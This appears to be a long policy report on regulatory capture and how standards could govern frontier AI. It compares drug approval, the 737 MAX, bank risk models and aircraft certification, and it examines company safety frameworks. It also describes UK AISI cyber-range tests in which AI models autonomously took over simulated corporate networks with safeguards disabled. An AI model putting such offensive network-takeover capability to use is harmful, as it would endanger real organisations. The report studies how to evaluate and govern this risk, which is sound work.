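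Later evidence supports the FDA on this last point. The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023, after a further trial confirmed that it helps patients, and to donanemab in 2024. Neither result shows that aducanumab works, and nobody is likely to find out, because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial and stopped selling the drug in 2024. By then Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had restricted coverage of the drug to patients in certain trials.

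Biogen tried to influence the FDA. An internal document described its "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". But it was the FDA that suggested a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's programme worried that such a broad label could damage the company's credibility. Biogen accepted it and apparently never told the FDA about these worries.

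The FDA officials seem to have wanted the drug to work, and they spent a year with people who wanted the same thing. Dunn had thought that one of the trials might be "a home run". This fits the idea of cultural capture better than that of a company overpowering its regulator, but the investigation can't show how much of the FDA's enthusiasm came from Biogen and how much from the lack of any good treatment.

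### Was aducanumab an exception?

The US health department's inspector general looked for similar problems in other approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covers 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug centre had approved through the pathway up to 2021. Investigators chose ten because interviewees had raised concerns about them, and the other 14 at random. They found serious problems with three of the 24, including aducanumab. BioCentury noted in *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) that the review had not uncovered malfeasance or systemic flaws.

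The inspector general's review relied heavily on the FDA's own files, which were incomplete. Aducanumab's file recorded only five meetings with Biogen in a year when congressional investigators counted at least 40. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it remained unknown whether such undocumented meetings were an aberration. The inspector general also didn't judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

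Another of the three drugs, eteplirsen, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2016 the FDA's review team opposed approval because the drug had too small an effect on a surrogate, the production of a muscle protein. The head of the drug centre approved it anyway, citing the lack of other treatments and the risk that the company would run out of money for research. The FDA's commissioner upheld the decision.

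The FDA later approved three more drugs for the disease based on similar effects. A reviewer of one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Concessions to one developer can therefore outlast the negotiation. Eteplirsen's weak result became a precedent without anyone writing a rule, whereas the FDA openly turned its agreement with Caption into a rule for later heart software and left out the numbers.

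### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. They answer to the company's managers but are supposed to judge compliance as the FAA would. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down. FAA (2021) lists among its main faults that it relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down, killing 346 people.

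The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA itself, to review how the flight controls had been certified. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it during development to work at low speed too, turning a "relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive system". The panel asked whether poor communication had helped the dangers of this change go unnoticed.

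The certification rules also contributed. Because the MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but the procedure did not properly address how several changes would work together or how pilots would cope with them. The panel warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

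The FAA was badly placed to notice what the rules had missed. It had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. A review panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

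In September 2020 the House transportation committee published its own investigation, which blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

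The main complaint about the FDA and Biogen was that they had too much contact, but the FAA needed to hear more from Boeing. The international panel suggested making the delegation procedure less bureaucratic so that it would not stifle communication. A regulator that avoids developers to stay independent still needs information, and developers can more easily withhold awkward test results from it.

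A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the work had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

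### Banks that estimate their own risks

Investigations of a single drug or aircraft can't easily show what would have happened under a different kind of standard. Bank regulation allows a better comparison, because regulators approved some banks' own models while other banks used a common formula.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate the capital it needed for corporate loans using either a standard formula with fixed risk weights or its own models of each borrower's probability of default. A supervisor had to approve each model. Once a model was approved, a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

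Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered approval to compare loans to the same firm in the same year. Suppose two banks lend to one firm, and supervisors have approved the first bank's model but not yet the second's. Both banks estimate the chance that the firm will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar. But only the first bank can reduce its required capital by giving a low estimate.

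Banks gave lower estimates of default risk when the estimates were used to set their capital requirements. The approved models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With an error of that size, if a model predicted 15 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, 20 to 25 would default. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

Two other patterns suggest that the banks were responding to incentives. Under the rules, slightly lowering an estimate saved much more capital when the borrower already looked safe, and the effects were much larger for such borrowers. They were also larger under the advanced version of the rules, which let banks estimate how much they would lose in a default as well as how likely a default was.

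Banks did not move their loans to the new approach in random order, which could have distorted the comparison. But they started with the loans they had the most data on, so the approved models should have been more accurate than the others. The high interest rates could reflect a lack of competition for some borrowers rather than hidden risk, though that would not explain why the low estimates were concentrated where they saved the most capital. The financial crisis cannot explain the errors either, because the models underpredicted defaults in both the downturn and the recovery. The evidence comes from only one country and ends in 2012.

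The study doesn't show that supervisors sided with the banks. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and even a determined supervisor would have struggled to spot a slightly low estimate. An AI regulator could have the same difficulty with a developer that runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer chooses the prompts, tools and time limits, and a lower score can let it avoid expensive safeguards.

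Behn and colleagues recommend simpler rules. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust the models, but a fixed formula can require as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets these international rules, agreed on a compromise. Banks can keep using their own models, but the resulting total of risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give.

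### Do prescribed standards escape capture?

Stigler's classic examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, were prescribed standards that US state legislatures had mostly fixed in law for everyone. Fixing requirements in advance may even suit established companies, if newcomers find them harder to meet. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that this can happen with rules that are good for the public. Large drug companies can afford the FDA's requirements for proof of safety and effectiveness far more easily than small ones can.

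The same problem of proof arises here. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large US textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the cost of complying kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could have kept the limits in place.

Companies have plenty of opportunity to influence Europe's AI standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the joint committee drafting the AI Act's harmonised standards. Of the 143 members it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, and only 9% came from civil society. Most charities can't afford to pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, as a large company can.

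This count of employers shows who took part, but not whose proposals the committee adopted. To find out whether industry had bent the standards in its favour, a researcher would have to trace particular changes in the text to the companies that wanted them and explain why those changes left the public worse off.

Industry also lobbied over the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The leading model developers could also discuss the drafts with the experts in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that this had given the companies privileged access. Meta refused to sign the final version, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, though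 it doesn't show how much the others gained.

Prescribed standards are therefore open to the same pressures, but outsiders have a better chance of seeing the result and objecting before it takes effect. Civil society groups could read drafts of the European code while the drafters were still revising them. In Biogen's case, two congressional committees had to review more than 500,000 pages of documents to learn how the company and the FDA had worked together, and by then the drug had already gone on sale.

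### Protections with some evidence behind them

Nobody has properly tested the usual protections against capture, so most of the evidence comes from cases where they were missing. One option is to separate the people who advise a developer from those who decide on its application. Dunn's office helped Biogen analyse its data and later recommended approval. The statisticians and outside advisers, who were less involved with Biogen, found the evidence much weaker. Their lesser involvement may not fully explain the difference, since statisticians also tend to be stricter about analyses that were not part of a trial's original plan.

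The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked the EMA in 2019 to separate scientific advice from the later evaluation of the same medicine. Separation means that a second team has to learn about the product from the beginning. That team may also reject something the first team accepted, which is how Moderna saw the FDA's refusal to review its flu vaccine. The second team would need to follow the first team's written advice unless new evidence justified departing from it.

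Independent advice is of little use if officials can avoid asking for it. In 2022 Congress told the FDA to create a council to keep its accelerated approvals consistent. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that the FDA specify when reviewers must consult the council. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

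The FDA has made more progress on record-keeping. The inspector general found references to 152 meetings in the files of the 24 drugs. The FDA had kept full minutes for half of the meetings and summaries for another 26%, but for the remaining 24% the files showed only that a meeting had taken place. For the working group on aducanumab, Biogen kept the records and emailed them to the FDA. The agency agreed to a recommendation to improve its documentation, which the inspector general closed as implemented, also in May 2026. Meeting records let a later reviewer see what a company asked for and when an official's position changed, though they won't stop the company from persuading the official.

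Outside reviewers can find problems that a regulator and a company have both missed. The international panel on the 737 MAX took about five months to identify weaknesses that remained after almost five years of certification, though it knew from the crashes where to look. The panel spent two weeks going through certification documents and data held by Boeing. The FAA also appointed an independent board to evaluate the redesigned MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Reviewers of an AI model would usually lack the clues an accident provides, so they would depend even more than the panel did on access to the developer's records.

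## How can a standard cover capabilities nobody had foreseen?

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI model had, for the first time, taken over one of its simulated company networks from start to finish. By December, two newer models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. A hacking test written at the start of the year would have been out of date by the end.

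### Eight months of hacking tests

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview got stuck on a second range, but The Decoder reported that it later cleared both.

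The range called The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April that ranges like this would soon be so easy that they could not tell the best models apart. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

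Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results still show how quickly a test of raw ability can go out of date, but under these conditions they don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

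Suppose a regulator had decided in January 2026 to refuse any model that could complete The Last Ones. In April, the rule would have stopped Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. By December, the rule would have treated Mythos Preview, which beat a weakly defended network three times in ten, the same as a model that beat a hardened one every time. It also would not have helped the regulator decide which safeguards could make either model acceptable.

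The regulator could have tried to leave room for progress. AISI tracks the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80% where METR used 50%. If that horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, so a test meant to last a year would have needed room for capabilities to grow about 2.8-fold. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, models would use up that room in about seven months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

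### Why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly

Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test for because people already know what a successful break-in looks like. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that approval regulation copied directly from medicine would suit frontier AI. Carpenter has studied the FDA for decades. Their objections mostly concern things that drug regulators can take for granted.

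A drug regulator approves a fixed molecule, so it can combine results from thousands of patients. Customers can change an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it act for longer and use more tools. It is unclear how much change makes it a new product, and therefore whether earlier safety data still apply.

The harms from AI are also much less certain. Doctors have long experience of drugs damaging the liver, and can measure how often and how badly it happens. With AI, people may foresee a harm but be unable to estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has foreseen. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a model with financial stress tests. Supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but they didn't test for a severe enough downturn caused by house prices.

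Approval at the point of sale may come too late for AI, because a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. A failed drug, by contrast, usually goes unused and harms nobody. One country's approval may also not be enough, because a model built in a country with weak rules can cause damage elsewhere.

Carpenter and Ezell consider several changes. A regulator could require approval before a large training run, before certain later modifications, or before a company operates a large data centre. It could also approve the activities of deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, though deployers often lack the expertise and access to test a model properly. Data centre operators might help detect unreported training, since training uses so much computing power.

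They also suggest beginning with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learning from them. US drug law developed this way. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and the duty to submit evidence before sale came decades later. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before the regulator has learned enough.

Some of these objections have weakened since 2024. AISI can now test an entire attack and estimate its cost, which is much closer to measuring liver damage than the tests available then. But someone still had to think of the danger before AISI could build the test range, so its success in testing for hacking gives little reassurance about harms nobody has imagined.

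### A fixed floor with negotiated additions

Aircraft regulators also have to judge designs they did not foresee when they wrote their rules. The FAA keeps a large body of general rules and adds to them for each new design.

A manufacturer seeking approval for a large passenger aircraft starts with the general rules in force on the day it applies. These cover subjects such as structure, flight performance, fire protection and evacuation, and many of them exist because of past accidents. The manufacturer normally has five years to finish before it must meet newer rules, so the requirements don't keep changing while it designs the aircraft.

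FAA engineers then look for features that the general rules do not adequately cover. For each one, the agency writes a special condition, which must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. It normally publishes the text and takes public comments. The FAA issued 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, including ones on the stairs between its two full-length passenger decks and on the landing gear loads when such a heavy aircraft turned on the ground.

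The certification basis is a single list of the general rules, the special conditions and any exemptions. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, for example by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Once the FAA accepts this plan, the manufacturer carries it out, and the FAA or people it has authorised check the results. Most of the bargaining is over the special conditions and the methods of proof. To depart from a general rule, a manufacturer must request an exemption or show that its alternative is equally safe.

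Setting conditions for each new feature, as the FAA does for aircraft, is more flexible than a single test protocol and gives developers less room than a wholly negotiated standard. It also leaves a record the regulator can reuse. The FAA can apply similar conditions to the next aircraft with the same feature and eventually write them into the general rules, much as the FDA turns requirements for one device into special controls for competing devices.

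A regulator can write a special condition for a new feature without anyone having understood that feature. In 2007 the FAA issued one for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within ten days in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not designed against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

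The FAA knew that the 787 had lithium-ion batteries, but it knew too little about the changes to MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to ask the right questions. An AI regulator could face a harder version of this problem, because an aircraft manufacturer chooses its novel features, while an AI developer may discover a new ability only after training has produced it.

### Adapting aircraft certification to AI

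*Certified Safe* proposes to address unforeseen capabilities by involving the regulator before training. The scheme has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's approval to pass from one to the next.

In the first phase, the developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator and reports how much computing power it intends to use. A model needs certification if its training will take more than $10^{26}$ floating point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The regulator can also require certification for a smaller model if it has an unusual design or is likely to have unusual abilities.

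The second phase ends with a training authorisation. The developer has to describe the model and its training data, give a timetable, and set out its safety and security measures. It also has to forecast how the model will perform at several checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. A board of independent experts and the regulator's staff checks whether the forecasts are reasonable.

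Suppose Halyard, the invented company that builds hacking models, predicts that halfway through training its next model will complete 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The regulator approves security measures suited to that level, with some margin for error. If the model completes 45%, Halyard may have to pause training or accept closer supervision. It could avoid this by predicting a very high score, but then it would have to pay for stronger protection from the start. The scheme therefore gives developers a reason to forecast honestly.

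During training, the developer and the regulator jointly write the certification basis and the plan of experiments. They have seen the early checkpoints but not the finished model, so they can respond to unexpected capabilities without fitting the criteria to the final results. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy the model and which safety measures must continue.

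The checkpoint forecasts are the most useful addition, because a score well above the forecast gives the regulator a reason to look harder even when nobody has foreseen the exact ability. But a checkpoint can only reveal abilities that someone tests for, and *Certified Safe* accepts that the forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly. A model can also improve after training if its user gives it more time to work. Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

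The certification basis for a frontier model would be hard to write because there would be very few existing rules to start from. A new aircraft is covered by general rules that engineers have developed over decades, and even the A380 needed only 32 special conditions on top of them. For a frontier model, the regulator and the developer would have to negotiate nearly every requirement. Until regulators had built up general rules, the process would resemble the FDA's private meetings more than aircraft certification.

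### What has aged since 2024

The compute threshold was supposed to keep the workload small. No model had crossed it when *Certified Safe* appeared, and *Certified Safe* expected only the largest future models to do so. The biggest training runs probably passed it within about a year. That matters because computing power is no longer a good guide to danger, as developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less of it. *Certified Safe* notes, for example, that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

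A fixed compute threshold therefore catches more and more models while missing smaller ones that have become just as capable. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this shorter gap might not hold for the recent jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview. Still, a regulator that approved a closed model with strict monitoring might find a similar model freely available within a year. The US government now selects models for review with a hacking benchmark instead of a compute threshold. This avoids the threshold's problems for hacking but could miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

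*Certified Safe* also assumed that a developer released a new generation every one to two years, which would leave time for five phases. AISI's comparison in April 2026 included GPT-5.4. By November, OpenAI had gone through GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and AISI's public report followed two weeks later.

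Some of these releases may have been improvements to an existing model, which would not need full certification. A regulator could examine only what had changed, as the FAA does with new versions of an approved aircraft. But the FAA approved the 737 MAX this way, and two of the planes later crashed. The approach would be even riskier for an AI model, because further training to improve one ability can change others, and nobody can identify which part stayed the same.

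A more practical response would be for the regulator to certify the developer's forecasting, security and testing procedures once, then review each model against them. This would be faster, but the regulator would learn less about each model and depend more on the developer's staff.

### Safety cases

The most flexible standard specifies only the conclusion that a developer must defend. A safety case, like those in the newer UN rules on automated driving, lets the developer choose how to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power, and extended them to offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people.

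A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, which a list of test scores does not do. Suppose Halyard wants to release a less capable model. A short version of its case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model will not let an unskilled criminal take over a well-defended company network | The claim holds if the model can't do this even without safeguards, and if nobody can make it much more capable after release | The two claims below |
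| The model can't take over such a network | Outside testers gave it every reasonable advantage on a network easier to attack than a real one, and it failed | Twelve failed runs with safeguards off, no defenders and a large token budget |
| Nobody can make it much more capable after release | Customers can use the model only through Halyard's servers and can't retrain it | A security audit and a test of the access controls |

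Setting the case out this way helps a reviewer find its weak points. Twelve failures are fairly weak evidence, because a model with a 22% chance of success in each run would still fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. A criminal could also try more than twelve times. A reviewer might ask for a hundred runs, or for evidence about how close the model came.

The reviewer could also ask whether customers can improve the model without retraining it, perhaps by connecting it to better hacking software or, as in the earlier Halyard example, running several copies together. If they can, the second claim would be false even though the audit was accurate.

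The advantage over a fixed test appears when Halyard's next model beats the network, and Halyard can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. Halyard can keep the same top claim, but now has to argue, with evidence from staged attacks and monitoring, that its safeguards will stop criminals from using that ability. The regulator doesn't have to revise its rules. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues expect AI developers to make a similar shift as models improve, from arguing that a model can't cause a catastrophe to arguing that they can control or trust it.

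Because of this flexibility, two developers could support the same top claim with evidence of very different quality, and a persuasive writer might make a weak case look strong.

### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared. The defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence team had managed the project.

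In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. A careful analysis could have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, the probable cause of the fire.

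Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias: they tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. She also points out that there is little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

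Her criticism applies strongly to AI. A developer usually writes its case when the model is nearly ready and a delay would be expensive. Its staff, who may honestly believe the model is safe, choose the tests, decide when they have tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, and interpret ambiguous results. In Halyard's case, nothing in the table would have prompted anyone to think of running several copies together.

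Haddon-Cave recommended that Britain keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have the people who operate the equipment do more of the work, and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. These changes are sensible, but a developer under pressure to release a model could write a short, readable risk case that was just as biased.

Other defenders have tried to build doubt into the method. Goodenough and colleagues, in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), have the writer list reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and then show that the evidence rules them out. Confidence grows only as the writer eliminates these doubts, so more favourable evidence of the same kind doesn't help. This approach would have made Halyard consider how its second claim could fail. But it still depends on someone thinking of the right doubt, and a developer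 may list only the doubts it can answer.

Defenders can also fairly reply that prescribed tests don't remove confirmation bias. A developer can just as eagerly interpret a passing score as proof of safety, and a fixed test gives a regulator less opportunity to challenge that interpretation. Leveson's point about the lack of evidence also applies here, because nobody has run a good comparison of accident rates under the two approaches. Industries that adopted safety cases usually changed their inspections, training and management at about the same time.

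The most promising protection is to pay somebody else to try to refute the case. An adviser whose job is to help finish the document, as QinetiQ's partly was on the Nimrod, is poorly placed to do this. AISI's work on Zero Energy is a better example. Its staff built a hardened network and let OpenAI's models try to take it over, rather than asking OpenAI to explain why they could or couldn't. Four days of testing were enough to rule out any claim that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the ability.

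## Who decides what counts as evidence under frontier safety frameworks?

AISI can show what a model can do, but the developer usually decides what follows from the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make that decision under a frontier safety framework they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023. It was meant to commit the company to certain safeguards before it knew how capable its next model would be, and so before the safeguards became inconvenient.

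### Three companies' rules on hacking

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI thought its own tests supported the rating.

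Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. To apply this threshold, Google DeepMind has to judge who the attackers would be and what they could do without the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but none for hacking. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability and restricts their use, though the policy does not specify which test results would require which safeguards.

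| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Threshold for hacking | None | High and Critical | A critical level based on added harm |
| Tests | The company chooses them for each model | Automated tests, with deeper expert study where needed | "Early warning" tests that the company chooses |
| Who judges the result | Senior executives, who approve a report on overall risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
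| Who may change the rule | The board | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | The company |

Unlike China's standard, none of the three frameworks contains a test protocol with a pass mark. This is partly sensible, given how quickly AISI's hacking tests went out of date. But the frameworks instead use words that the companies themselves interpret. Two experts could honestly disagree about whether a network is "reasonably" well defended, and under OpenAI's framework the company's leaders would decide.

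### What the companies have changed

Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its framework and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024. The most important documented changes have tightened the frameworks in some cases and loosened them in others.

| Date | Change | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|
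| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Its terms of service and monitoring will deal with it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The risk to the public would already have changed |
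| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its security to stop sophisticated insiders | It calls this a minor revision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back a model until the required safeguards are ready | Thresholds are hard to judge, and one company can't provide some safeguards alone |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds a further set of capability levels and stronger security against misuse | To identify and address risks earlier |
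| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the danger it is worried about more closely |

Before the 2024 change, Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The three-day delay probably didn't matter, but Anthropic itself decided how serious the breach was and wrote the new deadline.

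Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. Protecting a model from a skilled insider is very difficult, so the old wording may have been unrealistic. A regulator might have accepted that argument, but Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval to make the change.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave a general reason for its rewrite: as models become more capable, safety depends more on safeguards that work in practice. It promised to confirm that a rival had really changed the level of risk and to publicly announce any adjustment it made in response. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The critical essay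 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went furthest. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The new policy relies instead on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how dangerous its models are, and on a published list of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected and that governments had been slow to act. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had admitted that ruling out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

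The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, was cautiously sympathetic. It argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was harsher, listing the loss of the promise to slow or stop among his main complaints about Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

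Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since METR later had trouble with the same kind of threshold. But the original promise was meant to bind the company in exactly this situation, when a threshold was close and stopping would be expensive. Google DeepMind's revisions show that companies sometimes tighten their own rules, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

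### How law has attached to the frameworks

Since these companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have made some form of framework compulsory. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the most detailed account of what a framework should contain. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer of the most capable models that declines must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

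The code's safety and security chapter sets out what developers must assess and much of how they must do it. A developer must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one its model has not reached, and explain which risks it would accept. It must normally use independent evaluators. By the time it releases a model, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

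The developer still chooses the tiers, most of the tests and the acceptable level of risk, and the AI Office does not approve the model before release. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to step in after release to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

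The code has already affected what OpenAI writes. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for the code's four subjects. One subject, harmful manipulation, overlaps heavily with the persuasion risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

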